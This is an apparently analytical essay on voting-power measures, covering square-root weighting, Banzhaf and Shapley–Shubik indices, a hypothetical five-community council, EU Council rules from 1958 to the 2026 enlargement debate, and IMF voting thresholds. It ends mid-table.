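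The drawback of this match is that only about 16% of the possible coalitions in a large union could pass a proposal, because a value on a bell curve is more than one standard deviation above the average only 15.9% of the time. Życzkowski and Słomczyński consider this efficient enough, and point out that the figure does not keep falling as a union grows.

### Square-root votes in the council of five

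The square roots of 40, 25, 20, 10 and 5 are 6.32, 5, 4.47, 3.16 and 2.24, which add up to 21.20. The formula gives a threshold of ½ × (1 + 10/21.20), or 73.6%. The table compares this with a bare majority and a threshold of 58%. All the figures come from counting all 32 coalitions.

| Community | Population | Square-root votes | Banzhaf index, more than 50% | Banzhaf index, 58% | Banzhaf index, 73.6% |
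|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 29.8% | 38.5% | 30.8% | 33.3% |
| B | 25% | 23.6% | 23.1% | 23.1% | 22.2% |
| C | 20% | 21.1% | 23.1% | 23.1% | 22.2% |
| D | 10% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 15.4% | 11.1% |
| E | 5% | 10.5% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 11.1% |

At a bare majority, the new votes hurt D. Its vote share rises from 10% to 14.9%, but its swings fall from three to two. B, C and E used to need D's help to pass an instruction, but E now has enough votes for the three to pass one without D.

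At a threshold of 73.6%, each community's share of power is closer to its share of votes, but A now has a veto even over instructions, because the other four communities together have only 70.2% of the votes. Only six of the 32 coalitions can pass anything. The higher threshold makes power more equal only by taking influence away from the larger communities. A falls from ten swings at a bare majority to six, and B and C fall from six to four, while D and E still have two each.

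The formula relies on a bell curve, which is a good approximation for 25 members but a poor one for five. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2012) note in *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations* that five members can have only 117 structurally different weighted voting systems, so a small council can't produce every distribution of power. Checking every possible threshold shows that any between 55.4% and 59.6% matches power to votes better than 73.6% does. Thresholds in that range also leave nobody with a veto and let 12 coalitions win instead of six.

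We can also compare citizens' influence directly by dividing each community's swings by the square root of its population. The next table shows the results, scaled so that a citizen of A has an influence of 100 under each rule.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional votes, 51% | 100 | 57 | 64 | 55 | 26 |
| Square-root votes, more than 50% | 100 | 76 | 85 | 40 | 57 |
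| Square-root votes, 58% | 100 | 95 | 106 | 100 | 71 |
| Square-root votes, 73.6% | 100 | 84 | 94 | 67 | 94 |

A threshold of 58% gives citizens of the four largest communities almost equal voting power, although E's citizens still have less. Życzkowski and Słomczyński also propose a simpler formula, ½ + 1/√(π*M*), which depends only on the number of members, *M*. With five members, it gives a threshold of 75.2%. A, B and C together then fall just short of the threshold, and B, C, D and E have the same power despite their different sizes. A council this small would do better to count its coalitions than to rely on either formula.

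### Do citizens vote independently?

The square root rule assumes that citizens vote as if each tossed a fair coin independently. If they did, about 95% of votes in a community of a million would end within a tenth of a percentage point of 50–50. Real votes are rarely so close, because people in the same place hear the same news and often change their minds together.

Suppose instead that support for a proposal is equally likely to be anywhere from 30% to 70%, whatever the size of the community. Among 10,000 voters there are then about 4,000 equally likely results, so the chance of a tie is about 1 in 4,000. Among a million voters it is about 1 in 400,000. Each citizen of a community 100 times larger now has a hundredth of the chance of breaking a tie, so a fair rule gives that community's delegate 100 times the power, in proportion to population.

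The fair rule therefore depends partly on whether votes are much closer in large places than in small ones. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi tested this in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (2004), using US presidential elections by state from 1960 to 2000, elections to Congress and state legislatures, and European national elections from 1950 to 1998. They fitted a curve in which the winning margin, as a share of the vote, is proportional to the number of voters raised to some power. Penrose's rule needs an exponent of −0.5, while an exponent of 0 would mean that size makes no difference. The presidential elections gave −0.16, and the data as a whole suggested about −0.1.

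They also tested why the rule failed. They took the presidential vote in each of the 435 congressional districts, adjusted each year's results so that the national vote was tied, and randomly assigned the districts to imaginary states. The exponent was −0.494, almost exactly the −0.5 that Penrose's rule requires. The rule therefore works for states made up of unrelated districts, but it fails for real states because their districts tend to swing together.

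An exponent of −0.1 implies that a delegate's voting power should be proportional to population raised to 0.9. For the council of five, the target shares would be 38.0%, 24.9%, 20.4%, 10.9% and 5.8%, which hardly differ from the population shares. Gelman and colleagues hesitate to recommend this rule because it lacks the "Platonic appeal" of the other two, and they conclude that proportional votes are basically fair. But their data concern parties and candidates, and citizens might divide differently over a single instruction to an enforcer.

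### How a little agreement changes the fair rule

The case for proportional votes also holds when decisions are a matter of degree, such as how often the enforcer should inspect arms depots. In the model that Kurz, Maaser and Napel use, each citizen prefers some point on a scale. Each delegate adopts the position of their community's median citizen, who has as many fellow citizens on one side as on the other. The council then settles on the weighted median, where the votes on either side balance.

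In a community of *n* citizens, each has a 1 in *n* chance of being the median, so citizens have equal influence only if their delegates' power is proportional to population. If all citizens' preferences are independent, a larger community's median is more predictable and so more often close to the centre, where the council's decisions end up. Even with equal votes, a delegate from a community four times as large is twice as likely to be in the middle. Giving that delegate twice the votes then gives it four times the power, in proportion to its community's population. Square-root votes are therefore fair in this case too, though for a different reason from Penrose's.

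This head start nearly disappears when citizens of the same community have even a little in common. Consider communities of 10,000 and 40,000 people, where everyone in a community shares some random shift in opinion. By Kurz and colleagues' formula, a shift with 0.2% of the variance of individual opinions cuts the larger community's head start from 100% to about 3%. In larger populations, a shift with even less variance has the same effect. Kurz, Maaser and Napel call the square-root result fragile in the published version of this work, *On the Democratic Weights of Nations* (2017).

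Once the head start has gone, all orders of the delegates along the scale are almost equally likely. The Shapley–Shubik index, used here to measure influence and not a share of a prize, assumes that they are equally likely. In *Fair Representation and a Linear Shapley Rule* (2016), the same three researchers therefore recommend making each delegate's index proportional to population, and *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (2023) applies the same reasoning to EU countries. In the council of five, the original votes come fairly close to this for instructions but not for amendments, where A has 40% of the population but an index of 53.3%.

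Other standards of fairness lead to a similar divide. In *Welfarist evaluations of decision rules for boards of representatives* (2007), Claus Beisbart and Luc Bovens ask how much citizens benefit from the council's decisions, instead of how often citizens decide the outcome. If the interests of people in the same community are unrelated, square-root votes produce both the largest total benefit and the most equal benefits. If everyone in a community has identical interests, the largest total benefit requires proportional votes, but equal benefits require giving every community the same number of votes. A citizen then gains whenever her community gets its way, so a resident of E can expect as much as a resident of A only if both communities are equally likely to get their way.

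*On the Weights of Nations* (Barberà and Jackson, 2006) also finds that the votes that maximise total welfare depend on how citizens' preferences are related. According to Kurz and colleagues, the paper models each community as a set of blocks of like-minded citizens. Square-root votes are best if all blocks are the same size, so that a larger community has more of them. Proportional votes are best if every community has the same number of blocks, so that a larger community has larger ones.

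### Should a constitution ignore what citizens want?

Defenders of Penrose's rule reply that a constitution should not depend on the opinions people happen to hold when it is written. In *A Priori Voting Power* (2004), Felsenthal and Machover dispute the charge that measures ignoring actual preferences are worthless or inapplicable. Leech, whom Gelman and colleagues quote, bases the coin-toss model on rights, arguing that every combination of votes should count equally because each voter is free to vote either way. Życzkowski and Słomczyński argue more practically that a better model is hard to design because correlations between voters vary from issue to issue and change over time. They also cite work suggesting that these correlations tend to weaken.

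Gelman and colleagues accept that a constitution should ignore passing preferences. They note that nobody proposes giving Utah and Massachusetts extra electoral votes to compensate for being far from the national political centre. But a model can treat all voters equally without treating all combinations of votes as equally likely, for example by allowing for neighbours who tend to agree. Such models can justify square-root votes, proportional votes or anything in between.

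This seems to answer the argument from rights. We can ignore whether a community leans towards yes or no and still expect its members to lean the same way. Kurz and colleagues allow that there may be moral reasons to assume independence in a constitution meant to last, even if the assumption is false. They make no recommendation for the EU, but they consider independence the more fragile assumption and the one that needs special justification.

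### Communities of like-minded people

The election data come from states and countries where most people did not choose their neighbours for their opinions. Any conclusion about communities like Nozick's, where people settle with others who share their values, is therefore an inference. Kurz and colleagues mention such sorting, which economists call voting with one's feet, as one reason to expect agreement within communities. A right to leave would probably increase that agreement, since the people who disagree most have the most reason to go.

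If so, independence is an especially poor assumption for such a council, and giving every citizen equal influence requires giving each community power roughly in proportion to its population. Members of a religious settlement might agree about worship and still disagree about tolls on a shared road, so independence could be more realistic for some decisions than for others. But square-root votes would be fair only if members' opinions on tolls were almost independent of one another, and neighbours who use the same road probably have similar interests in the tolls.

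Like-mindedness also supports equal votes if the aim is for every citizen to benefit equally from the council's decisions. A council's founders would have to choose between these aims, because data about opinions cannot settle which kind of equality matters more.

Square-root votes and equal votes also let a community gain votes by splitting, which is a weakness where people are free to found new communities. Under a square-root rule, a community of 40,000 people would have 200 votes. If it split into four communities of 10,000, each would have 100 votes, for a total of 400. The same split would turn one vote into four under equal votes, and only proportional votes would leave the total unchanged.

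## What have the EU Council's voting rules done to member states' power?

In the EU Council, ministers from the member states adopt the Union's laws, usually together with the European Parliament. The Council's voting rules and membership have both changed repeatedly since 1958, so its history shows how each kind of change affects states' power. Ministers usually look for consensus, and the figures here describe what the rules allow, not how often one state outvotes another.

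### Luxembourg's worthless vote

The European Economic Community, the EU's predecessor, had six members in 1958. France, Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each, and Luxembourg had 1. A proposal from the Commission, the Community's executive, needed 12 of the 17 votes to pass.

Luxembourg could decide the outcome only if the other states in favour had exactly 11 votes. But each of the other five had an even number of votes, and even numbers can't add up to 11. Luxembourg was therefore a dummy until 1973, despite having 5.9% of the votes. (Proposals from elsewhere also needed the support of four states. Luxembourg could decide one of these if only the three large members supported it.)

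The other members had roughly the power their votes suggested. Petróczy, Rogers and Kóczy (2018), in *Brexit*, put the Banzhaf index at 23.8% for each large member and 14.3% each for Belgium and the Netherlands. Luxembourg lacked power because of the threshold. A count of the coalitions shows that with a threshold of 11, it would have had six swings, as many as Belgium had with twice the votes.

### The paradox of new members

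Luxembourg's position improved when the United Kingdom, Denmark and Ireland joined in 1973. The Community gave each of the four large states 10 votes, Belgium and the Netherlands 5 each, Denmark and Ireland 3 each, and Luxembourg 2. A proposal now needed 41 of the 58 votes. Luxembourg's share of the votes fell, but its votes could now pass a proposal that had exactly 40 votes from the other members. Those members could reach 40 in five ways, either with only the four large states voting yes or with any three of them joined by Belgium and the Netherlands.

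The table covers Luxembourg through the next three enlargements. The last column is its absolute Banzhaf measure for Commission proposals, calculated from the votes and thresholds.

| From | Luxembourg's votes | Threshold | Share of votes | Chance of a swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 1 of 17 | 12 | 5.9% | 0% |
| 1973 | 2 of 58 | 41 | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| 1981 | 2 of 63 | 45 | 3.2% | 5.1% |
| 1986 | 2 of 76 | 54 | 2.6% | 2.0% |
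| 1995 | 2 of 87 | 62 | 2.3% | 2.3% |

Greece's entry in 1981 helped Luxembourg most. Luxembourg, with 2 votes, now had a swing when the others had 43 or 44 votes, while Denmark and Ireland, with 3 votes each, had one when the others had 42, 43 or 44. Few of these totals were possible because most votes came in fives and tens. As a result, Luxembourg had 26 swings, as many as Denmark or Ireland.

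Steven Brams and Paul Affuso described this effect in 1976 and called it the *paradox of new members*. A new member can increase an existing member's power even while reducing its share of the votes. Kovács and colleagues say Brams and Affuso probably gave the first academic proof that Luxembourg had been powerless, and also found the paradox in the US Electoral College. Brams and Affuso's 1985 follow-up reportedly found that Luxembourg gained power with each enlargement. The counts above support this for 1973 and 1981, but Luxembourg's power fell when Spain and Portugal joined in 1986.

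The paradox arises because a new member changes the vote totals that the others can reach.

### Protecting a minority that can no longer block

Enlargement also changes which coalitions can block a proposal. Before Austria, Finland and Sweden joined in 1995, opponents needed 23 of the 76 votes to stop a proposal. Afterwards they needed 26 of 87, although the threshold for passing one stayed at about 71% of the votes. Two large states and Denmark, with 23 votes between them, could block a proposal in 1994 but not in 1995.

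Foreign ministers settled the resulting dispute at Ioannina, in Greece, in March 1994. Under the *Ioannina compromise*, if opponents had enough votes to block under the old rules but not under the new ones, the Council would spend a reasonable time looking for a solution with wider support. The compromise gave opponents time but no extra votes, so it does not change any of the power indices. Governments still valued it enough to bring it back in the 2007 negotiations over the Lisbon Treaty, and a new version took effect in 2014.

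### The Nice rules were fair but nearly paralysing

The Treaty of Nice prepared for the entry of many central and eastern European states. From 2007, when the Union had 27 members, a proposal needed 255 of 345 votes and the support of a majority of states. Any member could also ask for a check that the supporters represented at least 62% of the population, but supporters with enough votes almost always met this condition.

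Spain and Poland did especially well under the Treaty of Nice. Each had 27 votes, while Germany had 29 with about twice as many people as either. Kovács and colleagues report that Felsenthal and Machover's 2001 analysis found the treaty gave citizens of different states roughly equal power, but set thresholds so high that they essentially paralysed decisions.

Coleman's power to act is the share of all possible coalitions that can pass a proposal. For Commission proposals, it fell from 21.9% in the original Community to 7.8% under the 1995 rules. A bell-curve estimate for the Nice rules gives about 2%, because the threshold was two standard deviations above the average number of yes votes. The Union continued to pass laws despite this decline.

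### Poland's square roots and the Lisbon double majority

Governments then agreed to replace the negotiated votes with a *double majority*, which took effect under the Lisbon Treaty in November 2014. A proposal passes if at least 55% of the states (15 of 27) support it and those states represent at least 65% of the EU's population.

To block a proposal, opponents must also include at least four states. Germany and France have 33.75% of the population by the figures in *Voting power in the Council of the European Union*, so without this rule they could join with Italy, or even Denmark, to block a proposal that 24 states support. The rule changes the result for only about 20 of the 134 million possible coalitions, so most researchers leave it out of their calculations.

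Poland resisted the double majority in 2007 and demanded the Jagiellonian compromise instead, which would weight votes by the square root of population. The Czech Republic gave Poland some support but would not back a veto, and the other members opposed the proposal.

Kirsch, Słomczyński and colleagues (2018), in *Double Majority and Generalized Brexit*, used 2015 populations to calculate each state's voting power under both systems. The next table shows their Banzhaf indices for a Union of 28, which still included the United Kingdom. The Nice column is a bell-curve estimate for the 27 members before Croatia joined, and leaves out the conditions on states and population.

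| State | Population (millions) | Nice rules | Square-root votes | Lisbon rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 81.1 | 7.8% | 9.1% | 10.2% |
| Spain | 46.4 | 7.4% | 6.9% | 6.2% |
| Poland | 38.0 | 7.4% | 6.2% | 5.1% |
| Czech Republic | 10.4 | 3.7% | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| Malta | 0.4 | 0.9% | 0.7% | 1.8% |

The double majority favours the largest and smallest states at the expense of those in between. Germany benefits from the population requirement, while Malta benefits from the required number of states, where it counts as much as Germany. Medium-sized states gain relatively little from either requirement.

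Square-root votes would have reversed much of this, which explains why Poland wanted them and Germany did not. Yet Poland was isolated, even though by Kirsch and colleagues' figures square-root votes would have given 16 of the 28 states a higher Banzhaf index than the Lisbon rules, including Sweden, Portugal and the Netherlands. The other governments that stood to gain may have cared more about a rule the public could understand, or about finishing the treaty, than about a fraction of a percentage point of voting power.

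The Shapley–Shubik index also shows medium-sized states losing out if power should be proportional to population. *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* puts Poland's share of power at 6.8%, compared with 8.4% of the population. Twenty states have a larger share of power than of population, but only about a quarter of the Union's people live in them.

The Lisbon rules made decisions easier, as 13.2% of coalitions can now win. In 2023, a Franco-German working group proposed setting both the state and population requirements at 60%, which would raise the number of states needed from 15 to 17 out of 27. *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* calculates that this would cut the share of winning coalitions to 8.4% and shift power strongly to small states. Requiring 14 states and 61% of the population would raise the share to 20.8%, and no state would lose more than 2%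 of its current power index.

### What Brexit did to the states that stayed

When the United Kingdom left in 2020, every remaining state had a larger share of both the population and the number of states, so one might expect all of them to have gained power.

Kirsch and colleagues found that most states gained power, but unevenly. Poland's Banzhaf index rose by 29%, Spain's by 24% and Germany's by 17%. The index fell for the eight smallest states, from Croatia down to Malta, which lost 4.4%. By the Shapley–Shubik index, only the four smallest states lost power, and Germany gained the most.

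The main cause is rounding. The treaty requires the support of 55% of states, which is rounded up to the next whole number of states.

| Members | 55% of members | States needed | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 14.30 | 15 | 57.7% |
| 27 | 14.85 | 15 | 55.6% |
| 28 | 15.40 | 16 | 57.1% |
| 33 | 18.15 | 19 | 57.6% |
| 36 | 19.80 | 20 | 55.6% |

Brexit lowered the number of states needed from 16 to 15. Small states are useful as allies mainly because they count toward this number, so the change made them less valuable. Kirsch and colleagues also calculated that if the requirement had stayed at 16, Germany's index would have fallen by 2.7% and Malta's would have risen by 24%.

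If another state left the EU, a decision would still need the support of 15 states, but out of 26 instead of 27. Petróczy and colleagues found that such an exit would generally help small states and hurt large ones. Brexit would have had a similar effect if it had happened before Croatia joined in 2013, when the Union also had 27 members. By contrast, Kirsch and colleagues found that under the square-root system, Brexit would have raised every remaining state's power index by about 9%.

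All these changes are in states' shares of power, which can fall even when their chances of deciding a vote rise. Kirsch and colleagues note that, for Brexit, the ratio of a state's new to old absolute Banzhaf measure, which tracks that chance, is about 1.05 times the ratio of its indices, which give its share. Applying this factor turns Malta's 4.4% loss into a gain of about 0.6%. The small states therefore lost power relative to the large ones, but none of them became less likely to decide a vote.

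### A Union of 33 or 36

Kovács and colleagues examined two possible enlargements under the Lisbon rules. In the first, Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Kosovo, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Serbia join, for a total of 33 members. In the second, Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine join as well, for a total of 36.

If the six Western Balkan countries joined, they would add only 3.9% to the EU's population but raise the number of states needed to pass a proposal from 15 to 19. The largest states would lose the most power while the smallest would gain some, so the paradox of new members would appear again. Montenegro, with about as many people as Malta, would have a Banzhaf index of 1.80% in the Union of 33, compared with Malta's 1.74% in the present Union of 27. The six new members would together have 12% of the power, all of it taken from the larger states.

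The smallest states would lose this gain in a Union of 36. The three further members would raise the number of states required by only one, to 20, while the Union's population would be 14.5% larger than it is now. Every current member would have a smaller Banzhaf index than today. Germany's would fall from 12.2% to 10.1% and Poland's from 6.2% to 4.9%. Ukraine would have 5.4%, the fifth-largest share, though Kovács and colleagues had to use a 2022 population figure of nearly 41 million, and the war makes any such figure uncertain.

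They ask whether current members would support an enlargement that would leave each of them with less power. Some loss of share is unavoidable, however, because the nine newcomers would together have 18.6% of the total.

### When allies always vote together

Kovács and colleagues also treated each of several alliances as a single member that always cast all its votes the same way. The Weimar Triangle consists of France, Germany and Poland, and the Visegrád group consists of the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia. Their Nordic group includes Denmark, Finland, Sweden and the three Baltic states.

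| Alliance | Shapley–Shubik, 27 members | Banzhaf, 27 members | Banzhaf, 33 members | Banzhaf, 36 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France and Germany | 41.1% | 18.4% | 14.0% | 14.6% |
| Weimar Triangle | 49.6% | 21.7% | 15.9% | 16.7% |
| Six founding states | 58.6% | 38.0% | 24.8% | 25.8% |
| Ten members that joined in 2004 | 26.8% | 25.3% | 23.4% | 20.7% |
| Visegrád group | 14.4% | 14.9% | 12.5% | 11.5% |
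| Nordic group | 10.7% | 15.0% | 13.9% | 11.8% |

A permanent Franco-German alliance would raise the two states' combined Shapley–Shubik index from 31.7% to 41.1% but lower their combined Banzhaf index from 22.3% to 18.4%. The lower Banzhaf figure doesn't mean that the two states would decide fewer votes together, because an alliance also changes how often other states have swings.

The Visegrád group ranks above Germany by the Banzhaf index but below it by the Shapley–Shubik index, a rare reversal. The Nordic group ranks first by the Banzhaf index but fourth by the Shapley–Shubik index, behind Germany, France and Italy. Such reversals cannot happen in an ordinary weighted vote, where both indices always rank members in the same order. They can happen under a double majority because no single number describes a member's weight. The Visegrád group counts as four states but has only 14% of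 the population, while Germany counts as one state with 18.8%.

The indices probably differ because they emphasise coalitions of different sizes. If states vote by coin toss, about half vote yes, which is close to the 15 needed, so an alliance of several states can often supply the missing votes. The Shapley–Shubik index gives more weight to very large coalitions. A coalition of 20 states has enough members and can fail only for lack of population, which a large state is best able to supply.

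All six alliances would lose share in both enlargements. By the Banzhaf index, the three that include France and Germany would do slightly better in a Union of 36 than in one of 33, while the other three would do worse.

### The argument over vetoes in 2026

Foreign policy, taxation and the admission of new members still largely require unanimity rather than a double majority. Under unanimity, every state has a veto, so only one of the 134 million possible coalitions of 27 states can pass a proposal. Each new member doubles the number of possible coalitions, but still only one can win. The European Commission (2026) warned that unanimity would become harder to reach in a larger Union.

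On 6 October 2026 the Commission published proposals to prepare the EU for enlargement. It wants qualified majority voting on sanctions, tax fraud, fiscal measures in energy policy and intermediate steps in accession talks, according to The Brussels Times' *EU sets framework for expansion, hints at tougher safeguards for new members*. The previous month, eleven states, including France and Germany, had asked for limits on foreign policy vetoes, as Calea Europeană's *Comisia Europeană pregătește UE pentru o Uniune extinsă cu 30+ membri* reports.

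For sanctions and taxes, the Commission wants to use *passerelle* clauses, which let the Council switch to majority voting without a new treaty. But Verfassungsblog (2026) points out that using such a clause requires unanimity, so any state can block the switch. Unanimity may be easier to drop for the intermediate steps in accession talks. BiEPAG's *How to Overcome the Veto?*, an article from a Balkan policy group, notes that only the negotiating frameworks for the candidate countries require it at these stages, not the treaties.

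A veto also lets a state demand something in return for its consent, a kind of influence that the power indices don't measure. In October, Vedomosti's *ЕК предложила отказаться от права вето стран ЕС по санкциям и расширению* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Hungary would stop obstructing some preparatory steps in the accession talks with Ukraine and Moldova. Hungary's full support still depended on a Ukrainian law about the education rights of national minorities.

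European Western Balkans' *European Council to discuss enlargement policy reforms on 15 October* (2026) relays a Politico report that France, Germany and the Netherlands were among the states worried that enlargement would bring in new veto players. The Commission's answer is a safeguard in future accession treaties that would let the other members suspend a new member's votes in the Council if it seriously violated the Union's values. Calea Europeană reports that they could do so up to 15 years after it joined. Spieker (2026), in *Preparing for a Wider (But More Unequal) Union*, objects that the safeguard would violate the equality of member states and of their citizens, because it would apply only to newcomers and have a broader scope and lower thresholds than the existing procedure.

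Suspending a member's votes also changes the other members' power. If the Council recalculated its thresholds for the states that could still vote, a suspension would redistribute power as an exit does.

### A sixth community joins the council

The council of five communities would face the same problem. Suppose a sixth community, F, joins with 20 votes. An instruction would still need more than half the votes, now 61 of 120, and an amendment would still need two-thirds, now 80.

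The table shows each community's chance of having a swing on an instruction, from a count of all the coalitions.

| Community | Votes | Before F joins | After F joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| B | 25 | 31.3% | 31.3% |
| C | 20 | 31.3% | 25.0% |
| D | 10 | 18.8% | 6.3% |
| E | 5 | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| F | 20 | – | 25.0% |

A, B and E have the same power as before, but D loses two-thirds of its power. D could previously complete a majority with B and C, or with A and E, but neither combination now reaches 61 votes. D can still decide the outcome when the only others in favour are A and either C or F, but E can do the same with half as many votes.

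F's arrival also ends A's veto over amendments. The other communities used to have 60 votes, too few for the 67 they needed. With F they have exactly 80, so they can now rewrite the enforcer's rules against A's wishes.

A departure can have the opposite effect. If D leaves the original council, 90 votes remain and an amendment needs 60. Before, no two communities could amend the rules together, but now A can do so with either B or C. A would therefore have a reason to keep F out and drive D out. Whoever decides which communities belong to the council can change who controls the enforcer's rules without amending them.

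## How do the IMF's thresholds turn votes into vetoes?

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries that run short of foreign currency. Its 191 members have votes roughly in proportion to the money they put in, and the United States has always been able to block the most important decisions. It now has only about a sixth of the votes, far less than A's 40% in the council of five, so its veto depends on an unusually high threshold for those decisions.

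### Quotas, basic votes and thresholds

At the IMF, a *quota* is a member's financial subscription, not a voting threshold. It determines how much money the member must be ready to provide and how much it can normally borrow. The IMF measures quotas in Special Drawing Rights (SDRs), a unit whose value depends on five major currencies.

Each member has one vote for every 100,000 SDRs of its quota, plus the same number of *basic votes* as every other member. Ethiopia has a quota of 300.7 million SDRs and 4,459 votes, according to Yaregal (2026), in *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota*. Its quota accounts for 3,007 of those votes, and the other 1,452 are basic votes. The same 1,452 votes are 98% of Nauru's total but less than 0.2% of the United States'. Basic votes make up about 5.5% of all votes, so the United States has 17.4% of the quotas but only 16.49%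 of the votes. A 2006 study by Dennis and Robert Leech, cited by Petróczy, found that restoring basic votes to their original 1946 level would help poorer countries but still leave the United States with outsized power.

Members negotiate their quotas using a formula that is only a guide. It weights GDP at 50%, openness to the world economy at 30%, economic variability at 15% and international reserves at 5%. Actual voting shares still differ substantially from the formula's results.

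Each country sends a governor, usually its finance minister or the head of its central bank, to the IMF's Board of Governors. Most of the board's decisions need a simple majority of the votes cast, but some, such as a change in quotas, need 85% of all votes, so opponents with more than 15% can block those decisions. The United States has enough votes to do this alone, while Japan, which has the second-largest share, has 6.14%.

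An amendment to the IMF's founding treaty, the Articles of Agreement, needs the support of three-fifths of the members, together holding 85% of the votes. This is a double majority like the EU's. Three-fifths of 191 members is 115, rounded up, so any 77 members can block an amendment. The 77 smallest together hold less than 6% of the votes, and all of them would have to refuse their support to block an amendment, which the United States can do alone.

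### The veto player's falling index

The table shows some of Petróczy's results for the 191 members.

| Member | Banzhaf index, 50% threshold | Banzhaf index, 85% threshold | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.26% | 2.90% | 16.49% |
| Japan | 5.54% | 2.90% | 6.14% |
| China | 5.49% | 2.90% | 6.08% |
| Germany | 4.84% | 2.90% | 5.31% |
| France | 3.70% | 2.89% | 4.03% |
| Brazil | 2.05% | 2.58% | 2.22% |
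| Ethiopia | 0.08% | 0.15% | 0.09% |

At a 50% threshold, the United States has more power than its share of the votes, as a large shareholder does among many small ones. If every other member voted by coin toss, the United States would decide the outcome about three-quarters of the time, by a bell-curve estimate.

At 85%, the United States' index falls to 2.90%, the same as Japan's, China's and Germany's, although it has a veto and they do not. The council of five shows how this can happen. If an instruction needed 85 votes, A, B and C would all have to support it, and their votes would be enough without D or E. Each would have a veto and four swings, so A's Banzhaf index would be 33.3%, compared with 44% when 51 votes are enough. A's veto doesn't raise its index, because B and C have vetoes too.

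Japan, China and Germany have no formal veto at the IMF, but in Petróczy's count they come very close to having one. A veto player, such as the United States, has a swing in every winning coalition. Any other member's swings equal the number of winning coalitions that include it minus the number that do not, because every coalition that wins without a member would also win with it. Brazil's index is 89% of the United States', so Brazil belongs to about 94% of the winning coalitions. Japan, China and Germany each belong to more than 99%. At this threshold, a coalition can pass a proposal only if the members outside it hold no more than 15% of the votes. If Japan is outside, the other members outside must hold less than 9%, which almost never happens when members vote at random.

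At 85%, the decline in the United States' index is better explained by how few coalitions win than by coalitions that no longer need its votes, which Petróczy gives as part of the reason. The other members have only 83.51% of the votes, so no coalition can win without the United States. By a rough calculation from the members' votes, fewer than one in 10,000 coalitions win. The United States' chance of deciding the outcome therefore falls from about 75% to less than 0.01%, and almost every other large member decides it nearly as often. Ethiopia's index nearly doubles, but only because its own chance falls less steeply than the United States' does.

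### A veto against everyone else

The United States can stop a reform that every other member wants. If Japan is the only opponent, the reform passes with 93.86% of the votes. This is the main practical difference between having a veto and having many votes. The Banzhaf index barely reflects it, because the index gives equal weight to all 2¹⁹⁰ combinations of the other 190 members' votes, and only one of them is unanimous support. Coleman's power to prevent action has the same weakness, since it is 100% for the United States and more than 99% for Japan.

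The Shapley–Shubik index gives far more weight to nearly unanimous coalitions than the Banzhaf index does. Treating the small members as a continuous mass gives estimates of roughly 18% for the United States and 7% for Japan at the 85% threshold. At that threshold, the Shapley–Shubik index is much better than the Banzhaf index at separating the country with a veto from the countries without one, though the objection that it underestimates the largest member's power is partly valid at a 50% threshold.

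The coin-toss model is also especially doubtful here, because governments seldom propose reforms they expect to fail. Proposals that need 85% probably have wide support by the time they come to a vote, and a single country's veto matters most on these proposals.

### Keynes's warning and the case for simple majorities

The IMF's founders disagreed about high thresholds. In 1943, during planning for the Bretton Woods system, the Americans wanted major decisions to require four-fifths of the votes, which would give the United States a veto with its planned 33%. The British preferred simple majorities. John Maynard Keynes, who led their delegation, warned that the American plan might reduce the United States' sovereignty instead of protecting it, because groups of smaller countries could also block American proposals. Today, Germany, France, the United Kingdom and Italy could together block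 any proposal that needs 85% of the votes, since they hold 16.39%.

In *Voting power in the governance of the International Monetary Fund*, Leech (2002) used power indices to argue that Keynes was right. From the 1999 votes, he found that the 85% threshold severely limited the IMF's ability to make decisions and reduced the United States' influence to little more than its veto. He recommended simple majorities for all decisions, and argued that the United States should support this if it wanted more influence within a democratic IMF.

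His argument assumes that the United States mainly wants to pass its own proposals. Under a simple majority it would have a better chance of doing so, but the other members could also pass proposals it opposed. A country that is satisfied with the existing rules might reasonably prefer the veto, as the American delegation of the 1940s evidently did.

Simple majorities would also give the United States more power than its contribution justifies, with a power index of 23.26%. Leech proposed correcting this by repeatedly calculating each member's power and adjusting the votes until each member's share of the power matches its share of the quotas. The United States would then have fewer votes than its quota gives it now.

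### A threshold of 58% or 59%

Petróczy leaves the votes as they are and looks for the threshold at which power best matches votes, using several measures of the difference between the two.

One measure adds up the differences between power and votes for all members and is lowest at a threshold of 59%. Another squares the differences first, so that large ones count more, and is lowest at 58%. Both depend mainly on large members, because even a large relative mismatch for Ethiopia is only a few hundredths of a percentage point. Petróczy therefore also looked for the member whose power and votes differ by the largest factor. At 58% this is Japan, with a factor of 1.027, and no other threshold gives a lower maximum. The United States has 16.93% of the power at 58% and 16.49% of the votes.

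The formula Życzkowski and Słomczyński used for square-root votes in the EU gives a similar answer, 60.91%, but it relies on a bell curve, which fits less well when one member is nearly three times as large as the next.

Achieving this match would make it harder to pass ordinary decisions, because only 26.16% of coalitions can win at a threshold of 58%, and 23.28% at 59%, compared with about half at a simple majority. Decisions that now need 85% would become much easier to pass, and the United States would lose its veto over them.

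Petróczy argues that a threshold is generally easier to change than votes, which depend on negotiated agreements and economic data. At the IMF, however, the Articles of Agreement set the thresholds, and amending the Articles takes 85% of the votes. The United States would therefore have to consent to a lower threshold, as it would to Leech's proposal and to the double majority of votes and members that Rapkin and Strand proposed in 2006, which Petróczy mentions in her review of earlier work.

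### Losing votes and gaining power

Changes in quotas can affect power in unexpected ways even when the threshold stays the same. Suppose a new census transfers one vote from C and one from D to A in the council of five. The communities then have 42, 25, 19, 9 and 5 votes, and an instruction still needs 51. The table compares their power before and after the transfer, based on a count of all coalitions.

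| Community | Votes before | Votes after | Swings before | Swings after | Banzhaf index before | Banzhaf index after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 42 | 11 | 12 | 44% | 50% |
| B | 25 | 25 | 5 | 4 | 20% | 16.7% |
| C | 20 | 19 | 5 | 4 | 20% | 16.7% |
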